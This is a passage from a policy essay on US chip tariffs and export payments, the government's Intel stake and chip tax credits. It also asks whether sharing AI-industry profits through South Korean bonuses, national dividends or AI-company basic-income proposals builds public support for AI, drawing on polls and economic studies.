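An import tariff has since replaced the 15 percent demand. In January 2026 the government put a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The duty covers the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the export license requires an inspection in the United States first, so Nvidia has to import the chip and pay the duty instead of shipping it straight to China.

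The tariff's 25 percent rate matches the one Huang negotiated. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that he told a House hearing the administration had asked for 50 percent of sales, he had proposed 15, and he had accepted 25. The tariff gives the payment a firmer legal form than the 15 percent demand had, but it looks much like a tax on exports because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

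The tariff has probably raised little money. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties (Huamani and Rugaber, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Yet in July a department official, Jeffrey Kessler, said very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October, about 2 percent of its revenue, before it stopped shipping them (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). A 25 percent duty on all those sales would come to $600 million, or less if customs valued the chips below their final price. The halt has raised doubts about whether the licensing arrangement will last (AsiaOne, *Nvidia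 stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

Critics object that a payment doesn't make a dangerous export safer. The Pentagon has linked several of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, to the Chinese military. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", and the Commerce Department says applicants must meet extra security requirements. If those conditions are strict enough, they resolve the security concern, but they don't justify the government also taking a quarter of the price. An agency that earns money from each approval has a reason to approve more, even if $600 million is too small to influence the federal budget.

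### Tariffs and exemptions

The 25 percent duty does not apply to chips for American data centers, so it misses most of the AI boom. The government was due to review this exemption by July 1, 2026, but had published nothing about it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

Officials have been considering much wider duties. A proposal in August would have covered consumer electronics and servers (Ramesh, 2026, *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors*). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The government left chips out of the separate tariffs it announced in November over foreign overproduction because Section 232 already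 covered them (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*).

The main criticism of a broad tariff is that American buyers would pay much of it. A 25 percent duty on the full price of a $7.8 million Rubin rack would be nearly $2 million. Buyers could normally get suppliers to absorb some of that, but a memory maker that can sell its entire output elsewhere has little reason to cut its price for Americans.

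Supporters reply that the tariff is meant to change where companies build, and that those that build in the United States can avoid it. The threat may well influence where companies build plants they have not yet planned. But it can't increase American chip production soon, because a memory plant takes three to five years to build. In the meantime, buyers without an exemption would pay the duty.

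Exemptions also lead companies to bargain with officials. A company that imports $10 billion of chips a year would save $2.5 billion a year if officials accepted its promise to invest, so it would have a strong incentive to announce a large plan. Officials would have to decide what counts as a commitment and what to do if the company later delays the investment.

### A tenth of Intel

Intel, which designs and makes processors, lost $18.8 billion in 2024 and has struggled to compete with TSMC and Nvidia. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares, about 10 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a program to make secure chips for the military.

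The government paid $20.47 a share for its Intel stake when the market price was $24.80, a paper gain of about $1.9 billion on the first day. Intel closed 2025 at about $37 a share, which made the stake worth $16 billion. Each $10 change in the share price changes the stake's value by $4.3 billion.

To justify taking stock, the Commerce Department can rely on its broad power under the CHIPS Act to make agreements on terms it considers appropriate. Critics doubt that this power covers stock, since the law mainly describes financial help as grants, loans and loan guarantees. They also complain that the government made Intel give up shares for money Congress had meant as a subsidy. Lutnick answered that taxpayers should get something back for their money. Intel received the $5.7 billion sooner and without the construction milestones attached to the original grants.

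Lutnick's answer is partly persuasive, because the public now gains if Intel recovers, but the grants already let the government share unexpected profits. Under the CHIPS Act funding rules of 2023, a company that received more than $150 million had to pay back part of any cash flow that exceeded its forecast by an agreed margin, up to 75 percent of the grant. A $6.4 billion grant like Micron's could therefore return up to $4.8 billion. The Intel deal canceled this provision for the $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. The government gave up a limited claim on unexpected profits, and some control over construction, for a stake whose value has no upper limit but can also fall.

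The government's stake in Intel gives it a conflict of interest, because it also sets tariffs and export rules for Intel's competitors. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which limits its influence inside the company, but it still benefits if Intel succeeds. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its manufacturing business, so a sale of that business would be costly for other shareholders.

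Taiwan's stake in TSMC gives the public a share of very large profits, whereas the American government bought a stake in Intel, which was losing money. The American government could obtain those shares because it still owed Intel grants, and it had no similar leverage over Nvidia.

### The investment tax credit

The biggest subsidy may be the least noticed one, a tax credit that Congress added with the CHIPS Act as Section 48D of the tax code. The credit was originally worth 25 percent of what a company spent on a qualifying chip plant and its equipment. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for plants and equipment that enter service after 2025. A company that spends $20 billion on a plant now gets $7 billion instead of $5 billion. The amended law requires construction to begin by the end of 2026.

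The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2022 that the credit would cost $24 billion over ten years. That figure is probably far too low. It predates the higher rate and many of the largest investment plans, and the law does not cap the total. If $100 billion of spending qualified at 35 percent, the credit would cost $35 billion, almost as much as all the manufacturing grants in the CHIPS Act.

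The American credit, unlike the Korean one, pays out in cash if a company owes too little tax to use it. Intel can therefore benefit in a year when it loses money, and a memory maker can keep building with government help during a slump.

As with the Korean credit, some of the money probably goes to plants that companies would have built anyway, though the industry says they would have built them elsewhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2020 that building and running a chip plant for ten years cost about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. The association is a lobby group that wanted subsidies, but companies did concentrate their advanced plants in Asia before the law passed. The industry's argument is good for the first plants in a new location but weaker for a memory maker earning record margins, which might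 accept higher American costs to avoid tariffs or please its customers.

### General taxes and private deals

The tax credit and corporate tax apply to every company that meets the published conditions, while the 15 percent demand and the Intel stake came from talks with particular companies. The chip tariff has features of both. The duty is public, but officials tied the H200's route to a rate that Huang had already accepted, and they may decide future exemptions company by company.

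A revenue share negotiated with the government can discourage investment even when the company agrees to it. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing and making chips that it can sell in only one market, for $150 million. If the government takes 15 percent of revenue, the company makes a profit of $27.5 million. If the government waits until the chips are finished and then demands 50 percent, the company will still accept, because $75 million is better than unsold stock. But a company that expected this demand would not have developed the chip. The same hold-up problem can arise when workers bargain after a plant is built. A legislature can also change a tax rate, but it has to do so in public and for everyone, which makes it harder to target a single product.

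Private deals are also harder to check. The public learned of the 50 percent request only when a House committee released Huang's testimony in December 2026. Courts may offer little help, because the company best placed to sue needs the license. Teter thought the 15 percent demand had no legal basis, yet Nvidia could simply decline to pay and hope the government would not retaliate.

The government can reasonably ask for more than ordinary tax from a company that receives a grant or permission to sell to China, but it doesn't need a separate deal with each company. The 2023 funding rules showed that the government can publish a formula for sharing unexpected profits before anyone applies for a grant. Huang told the House that Nvidia would comply with a revenue-sharing rule if the government adopted it through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry.

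Ordinary tax also raises more than the 25 percent tariff. Nvidia's operating profit for the first nine months of fiscal 2027 was $194.8 billion, based on the company's figures. One extra percentage point of tax on that profit would raise about $1.9 billion. The tariff could have raised at most $0.6 billion from Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to China, about a third as much.

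## Whether sharing the gains raises political support for AI

One political argument for sharing the profits of the AI boom is that people who receive part of the gains, or expect to, will support AI and the policies that favor it. Such policies include tax credits for chip plants, permits for data centers and looser limits on replacing workers with machines. This is a stronger claim than that people like receiving money. Someone can enjoy a payment and still want strict rules on AI, or thank the government for it without thinking about AI at all.

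### Four ways it could work

The simplest way sharing the gains could raise support for AI is through self-interest. A person who owns Nvidia shares loses money if governments restrict data centers, so she has a reason to oppose restrictions. A larger stake gives her a stronger reason, but few people have large stakes. For example, SK hynix and Samsung's chip division employ about 113,000 people, roughly one for every 400 South Korean voters.

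Whether people think the division of profits is fair doesn't depend on whether they receive a share. A shop owner who earns nothing from the boom may accept it if she thinks the people who profited worked for their money and pay their taxes, and an investor who has done well may still think the division is unfair.

People also compare themselves with those around them. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Employees who earned less than most people in similar jobs became less satisfied and more likely to look for work elsewhere, but those who earned more did not become more satisfied. If chip bonuses work the same way, they could reduce goodwill among people who miss out more than they increase it among recipients.

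Lastly, people have to notice a benefit and know whom to credit. An Alaskan who gets a yearly dividend knows where it comes from, but a young Korean whose rent is lower because of the Future Fund may never connect it with memory chips. Even a cash payment can leave the credit unclear. In Taiwan, the opposition passed the NT$10,000 payment and a reluctant government sent it out, so residents could credit either of them, TSMC, or nobody.

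### South Koreans were relaxed about AI before the windfall

South Korea seems at first to support the claim that sharing the gains from AI raises political support for it. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 50 percent of Americans.

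But the interviews ended in April 2025, five months before SK hynix removed its cap on bonuses, and the government had collected much less corporate tax in 2024 than in 2022. The bonuses and tax receipts of 2026 therefore can't explain why South Koreans were so relaxed. Pride in the industry may have helped a little, since SK hynix was already earning well from high-bandwidth memory.

Other countries don't fit the pattern either. The United States is home to Nvidia, which earned more from AI than any other chip company at the time, yet Americans were among the most worried people in the survey. In India, which has hardly any chip manufacturing, only about a fifth were mainly concerned. The causation could also run the other way, or chip profits and support for AI could have a common cause. A country that is enthusiastic about new technology and teaches it well is more likely to develop a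 successful chip industry.

Pew's question also measures how people feel about AI, not whether they support any policy. Most South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited, and someone with mixed feelings may still want tough rules for AI companies.

A better test would compare similar people who received very different amounts. Samsung's workforce allows such a comparison, because its memory engineers expect bonuses roughly 100 times what its phone workers got. A survey of both groups before and after the agreement could show whether the money changed their views of AI, though researchers would have to separate the effect of the bonus from that of resentment between the divisions.

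### What South Koreans told pollsters in 2026

The polling company Realmeter surveyed the public in April 2026, while Samsung's unions were planning their strike. *Seven in 10 people say Samsung Electronics labor union strike is inappropriate* (Jo, 2026) reports that 69.3 percent considered the union's bonus demand and strike plan inappropriate, while 18.5 percent considered them appropriate. Opposition was above 60 percent in every age group and highest among people in their 60s, at 81 percent.

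The question's wording probably raised the first number. The answer "inappropriate" included the reason that the demands were excessive and could undermine industrial competitiveness, while "appropriate" included the reason that workers were exercising a legitimate right. The question also combined the bonus with the strike, so someone who liked the bonus but feared a strike had no good answer. Jo gives no sample size, which makes the differences between age groups hard to judge. Still, wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

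In a survey of employees published in July, 65 percent agreed that companies should share excess profits with subcontracted and irregular workers, according to 이데일리's *원청만의 몫 아니다"…직장인 65%, 기업 초과이익 공유 찬성* (2026). This is compatible with the Realmeter result, because people can object to a very large bonus for a few and still want companies to share profit more widely. But respondents could agree with the principle without giving anything up, and some of them would have gained from it.

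In March 2026, after the chip boom had pushed the Kospi to a record, Hankook Research surveyed 1,000 adults about rising share and property prices. It found that 59 percent felt left behind by other people's stock market gains, up from 44 percent in 2022. Only 46 percent of stock investors had made money in the previous two years, although the index had more than doubled.

Of all respondents, 76 percent said that recent economic changes had made their lives less secure. Even among those whose net worth had grown, 69 percent said so, compared with 91 percent of those whose wealth had shrunk. The survey had no questions about AI, and expensive housing could explain much of the insecurity, since a family whose apartment has gained value still has to pay more for the next one.

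By autumn most investors were losing money. 한국갤럽's *데일리 오피니언 제684호* (2026), a Gallup Korea telephone poll of 1,000 adults in late November, found that 49 percent had owned or traded Korean shares or funds that year. Of these investors, 69 percent reported losses and 20 percent reported gains. About one adult in ten had therefore made money on these investments in the chipmakers' best year ever, while about one in three had lost money. Ownership was more common among office workers, managers and people who described themselves as well off, so even a rising market would have left out many of those who most need reassurance.

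The government got little credit for the boom. In 한국갤럽's *데일리 오피니언 제677호* (2026), an October poll of the same size, 35 percent said the government was handling the economy well and 47 percent said it was doing so badly. Critics of economic policy outnumbered supporters for the first time under President Lee Jae Myung. His ratings in all seven policy areas had peaked in March, while SK hynix's quarterly operating profit more than doubled from the first quarter to the third.

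| Policy area, October 2026 | Doing well | Doing badly |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 48% | 32% |
| Foreign policy | 43% | 38% |
| Economy | 35% | 47% |
| Labor | 34% | 37% |
| Property | 19% | 61% |

The table leaves out North Korea policy and official appointments. Property was the most common reason people gave for disapproving of Lee, and his ratings might have been even lower without the chip boom. The poll is still evidence against the idea that a national windfall automatically makes a government popular. Welfare policy had the best rating, which fits the idea that people reward benefits they can see, but the poll doesn't link that rating to chip revenue.

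### A financial stake and a change of vote

Experiments in other fields can show cause and effect better than these polls can. Jha and Shayo's *Valuing Peace* (2019) is the closest test of giving people a stake. Before the 2015 Israeli election, the experiment randomly gave some of 1,345 likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth $50 or $100 and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks, without sending any political messages. Those given assets became 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process.

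A hundred dollars is too little for anyone to change their vote to protect it. Jha and Shayo found that trading had made participants more aware of what conflict costs the economy and less opposed to concessions. A small stake in chip companies might likewise lead people to think about the economic cost of restricting AI.

Two features of the experiment call for caution. Participants had to follow and trade their assets, whereas most people with a claim on a public fund would never look at it. Israeli shares also did well during the experiment, so the study does not show how people's political views change when their shares halve, as SK hynix's did in 2026, which might teach them that the AI boom is risky.

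Regular cash payments can also raise support for the government that makes them. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) studied a monthly payment to roughly the poorest tenth of households in Uruguay. A household qualified if its score on a poverty formula passed a cutoff, so the researchers could compare families just on either side of it. Those who qualified were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favor the government. The payments were large relative to their income, and the government had just taken office promising them. A Korean government that paid a dividend would probably also gain support for itself, but the dividend would do little to raise support for AI.

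### Compensation for people who lose

In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) studied people harmed by an economic change rather than people who received money. He combined eight years of data on American plants with presidential votes. Voters punished the president's party more for local jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost for other reasons, especially when the work had moved abroad. But between 2000 and 2004, they punished it less where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support.

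This suggests that compensation can reduce a backlash if it reaches the people who were hurt, but it does not show that compensation makes anyone like trade. Unlike in the Israeli experiment, the places were not chosen at random. A county where workers get more help may also have stronger unions or better officials, which could affect how people vote.

The people who profit from the AI boom are mostly not the people it harms. An SK hynix technician gains when the company sells memory for AI systems that may replace a translator or a junior programmer. Raising the technician's bonus does not help the programmer, and a small equal payment to everyone would help her only a little. If she earned 40 million won a year and was out of work for a year, a payment of 250,000 won would replace less than 1 percent of her lost income.

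### The rebates that few people noticed

Carbon taxes are the best-known example of governments giving money back to people to win support for an unpopular policy. In 2019 Canada introduced a federal carbon charge in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own, and returned most of the revenue to households. A family of four in Ontario received C$307 (about US$230) in the first year. Economists expected most households to get back more than they paid directly.

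*Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the change. It also surveyed people in Switzerland, which returns part of its carbon tax as a discount on health insurance bills. The rebates did little to raise support for carbon pricing. Many people in both countries did not know they received anything, or thought the amount was much smaller than it was.

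The researchers told some respondents the true size of their own household's rebate. This raised support modestly in Switzerland but not in Canada, where it may have deepened the division between parties because opponents of the tax tended to distrust the claim that they came out ahead. Canada later switched to quarterly payments and renamed the rebate to make it more visible, but the charge on consumers remained unpopular, and the government ended it in April 2025.

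One advantage of a chip dividend over a carbon rebate is that recipients would have no new price to resent. Drivers saw the carbon charge every time they bought fuel, while Samsung and SK hynix pay the tax that would finance a dividend. But the costs of AI can be just as visible as a fuel price, such as when a company replaces staff with AI or the memory shortage makes a laptop more expensive. The Canadian result also suggests that people who already distrust AI, or the party handing out the money, would discount the benefit.

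South Korea's Future Fund is even less visible to the public than the Canadian rebate was in its first year, because most of its money is in a reserve and most of the rest pays for programs that also get money from elsewhere. This would be a poor design if the aim were to win political support, though a fund can be worth having for other reasons.

### Resentment of large bonuses

A bonus for a few people can create opponents. Seoulz, an English-language site about South Korean business, describes a protest by small shop owners against Samsung's union, which they called "a powerful union enjoying some of the country's highest wages". Images of the protest spread quickly on Korean social media. One protest is weak evidence of what shop owners in general think, but the Realmeter poll suggests many people shared the protesters' irritation.

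They were angry at the union, but not at chips or AI. When Realmeter asked what worried people most about a halt in production, a third chose a loss of confidence in the country's chip industry. Another 26 percent chose the damage to suppliers and the domestic economy, and 18 percent chose falling behind competitors such as TSMC. The question offered no reason to welcome a halt, but the answers still reflect a desire for the industry to succeed. So far, people seem to have resented the bonuses while still supporting the chipmakers.

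Samsung's device workers may also have no reason to oppose the AI boom, because they want a share of the chip profits it produces. South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026) reports that the 100-fold gap between chip and device workers' bonuses led to calls for "same company, same rights".

Fear of losing work is a more direct threat to support for AI. The Straits Times reports that the unions at Hyundai Motor and its affiliate Kia want job guarantees before the companies introduce Atlas, a humanoid robot. Hyundai's union is also seeking a share of profit, but if that were enough to win workers over, the union would not need the guarantees as well.

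The two demands make sense together because a worker gets a bonus only while employed. Suppose someone with 15 years left before retirement earns 100 million won a year and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that robots will soon push her into a job paying half as much. Her expected loss is 20 percent of 50 million won a year for 15 years, or 150 million won. A yearly bonus of 10 million won would just about cover this if she could count on receiving it for all 15 years, but she would lose the bonus if she lost the job. A guarantee of work or income is therefore worth more to her than its average cost suggests, and a share of profit does not include that guarantee.

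The labor ministry's September guidelines don't let unions force an employer to bargain over the decision to introduce AI. This could reduce political support for AI, because workers who have no say in that decision may turn to politicians for limits on AI itself.

### How the parties responded

South Korea's two main parties agree more about the bonuses than about cash for citizens. President Lee, of the Democratic Party, questioned strikes over a share of profit. Two weeks later, according to 박, lawmakers from the opposition People Power Party held a seminar where speakers called for a law to rule out such strikes. Even Democratic Party voters opposed the Samsung strike. Realmeter found the strongest opposition, 80.7 percent, in Gwangju and the surrounding Jeolla region, where the party usually wins by a very wide margin.

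Opposition lawmakers have also attacked the bonuses as unfair to other workers. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Woo Jae-jun of the People Power Party put the device workers' complaints to Choi Seung-ho, the leader of Samsung's chip workers. When asked about subcontractors, Choi said the union would consider their contribution in the 2027 talks, 권 reports. His answer doesn't commit the union to anything, but it suggests that such criticism has some effect.

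Cash payments to citizens divide the parties much more sharply, and the governing side has also been divided over them. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) reports that a day after Kim Yong-beom proposed his national dividend in May, President Lee wrote that Kim had meant excess tax revenue, and that reports of a dividend from companies' excess profits were "fake news". Two days later Lee Byung-tae, the vice chair of the president's committee on regulation, attacked the idea as a product of a feudal view of companies and a violation of shareholders' rights, 박 reports. His objection makes sense only if the dividend would be funded by a new levy.

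In July a petition to the National Assembly asked the government to stop considering ways to recover the chipmakers' excess profits. It collected 5,634 signatures in two days, according to 박. A petition needs 50,000 within 30 days to go to a committee. The signatures are a sign of organized opposition, probably including shareholders, but they don't measure public opinion.

이데일리 reports that the idea of a dividend returned on November 30, when the Democratic Party's leader, Kim Min-seok, said that with real incomes falling, it was time to consider a "national dividend" or "K-bonus" from excess tax revenue. Parliament was about to pass the 2027 budget, so it was practically too late to add one. *‘K보너스’ 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나* (이, 2026) describes a theoretical way to pay for it, which is a supplementary budget in early 2027 that draws on the Future Fund's reserve. Paying 52 million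 people 250,000 won ($190) each would cost 13 trillion won, about a tenth of that reserve.

Critics replied that the extra revenue was temporary and would do more good if invested or used to reduce debt, 이 reports. The opposition leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, called the proposal populism. On December 3, Kim Min-seok defended it by pointing to the role of the state and the public in the industry's success, according to 이.

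Neither side in the dividend dispute wants to slow down the chip industry. The Democratic Party wants to spend the proceeds, partly on more chip plants, and the People Power Party wants to protect the companies' freedom to invest. Politicians seem to support the industry because of its importance to exports and tax revenue, and they did so before anyone had agreed on how to share the money. The dispute could still weaken support if voters came to see the AI boom as one party's project, as happened with Canada's carbon charge.

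### What AI companies have proposed

AI leaders including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have suggested a basic income funded by taxes on their industry, according to Semafor. Their proposals differ in how specific they are and in who would pay.

Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) has the most precise formula. Each year, large companies would give an American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land. The fund would give each adult citizen cash and shares. Amodei suggested in a 2025 interview with the news site Axios that AI companies pay perhaps 3 percent of their revenue from model use. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth. Musk has talked of a "universal high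 income" without explaining how to pay for it.

| Proposal | Who pays | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Large companies, in shares, and landowners, in cash | Shares and cash every year |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI companies, from revenue | For the government to decide |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Not settled | Returns from a public fund |

A 3 percent tax on Anthropic's revenue, which was a little over $44 billion a year in May 2026, would raise $1.3 billion, or about $4 for each American. Under Altman's formula, a chip designer worth $5 trillion, roughly Nvidia's value in autumn 2026, would hand over $125 billion in shares, or about $370 for each American. A tax on AI developers' revenue would also leave out the chip companies, which have made most of the profit so far, and developers that lose money would still have to pay it.

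Altman's plan has other advantages for building political support. People would own shares in their own names, as in the Israeli experiment, and would see them every year. But the plan is much harder on existing shareholders. A company that handed over 2.5 percent of its equity each year would give away more than a fifth of it in ten years, and investors who expected this would pay less for its shares from the start.

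None of these plans has become law, and proposing a tax does not commit a company to paying it. After OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned about 26 percent of the company, which gives the charity a claim on its profits. This is a real transfer of value, but citizens are not entitled to the money and have little reason to notice it. The Canadian surveys suggest that the foundation's stake will do little to raise public support for AI.

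The proposals also include little about timing. If AI displaces many workers before a fund has grown, the payments will arrive after people have formed their opinions. Margalit's results support a narrower program that could start sooner, such as income support and retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. But it is harder to prove that AI eliminated someone's job than that a plant moved abroad, so a program open to everyone who loses a job would probably work better.

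### Countries with no chip profits to share

South Korea and Taiwan can debate dividends because they tax some of the most profitable companies in the world. Most other countries buy AI services and the chips that run them from abroad, and pay the high memory prices that finance Korean bonuses.

These countries could tax the use of AI, as Amodei suggests, but that wouldn't bring in much. A country of 50 million people that spent $2 billion a year on foreign AI services would raise $60 million from a 3 percent tax, or $1.20 per person, and its own users would pay some of that through higher prices. They could also buy shares in the companies that earn the profits, as Norway's oil fund does, but a country needs savings first. Altman's fund would pay American citizens, although AI companies earn money from users all over the world.

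Low worry about AI in India suggests that people can be comfortable with it without receiving any of the profits. Governments that want support for AI but have no windfall to share will have to rely on its usefulness and on protecting people who lose work. Both also matter in South Korea, where most people will never receive a chip bonus.
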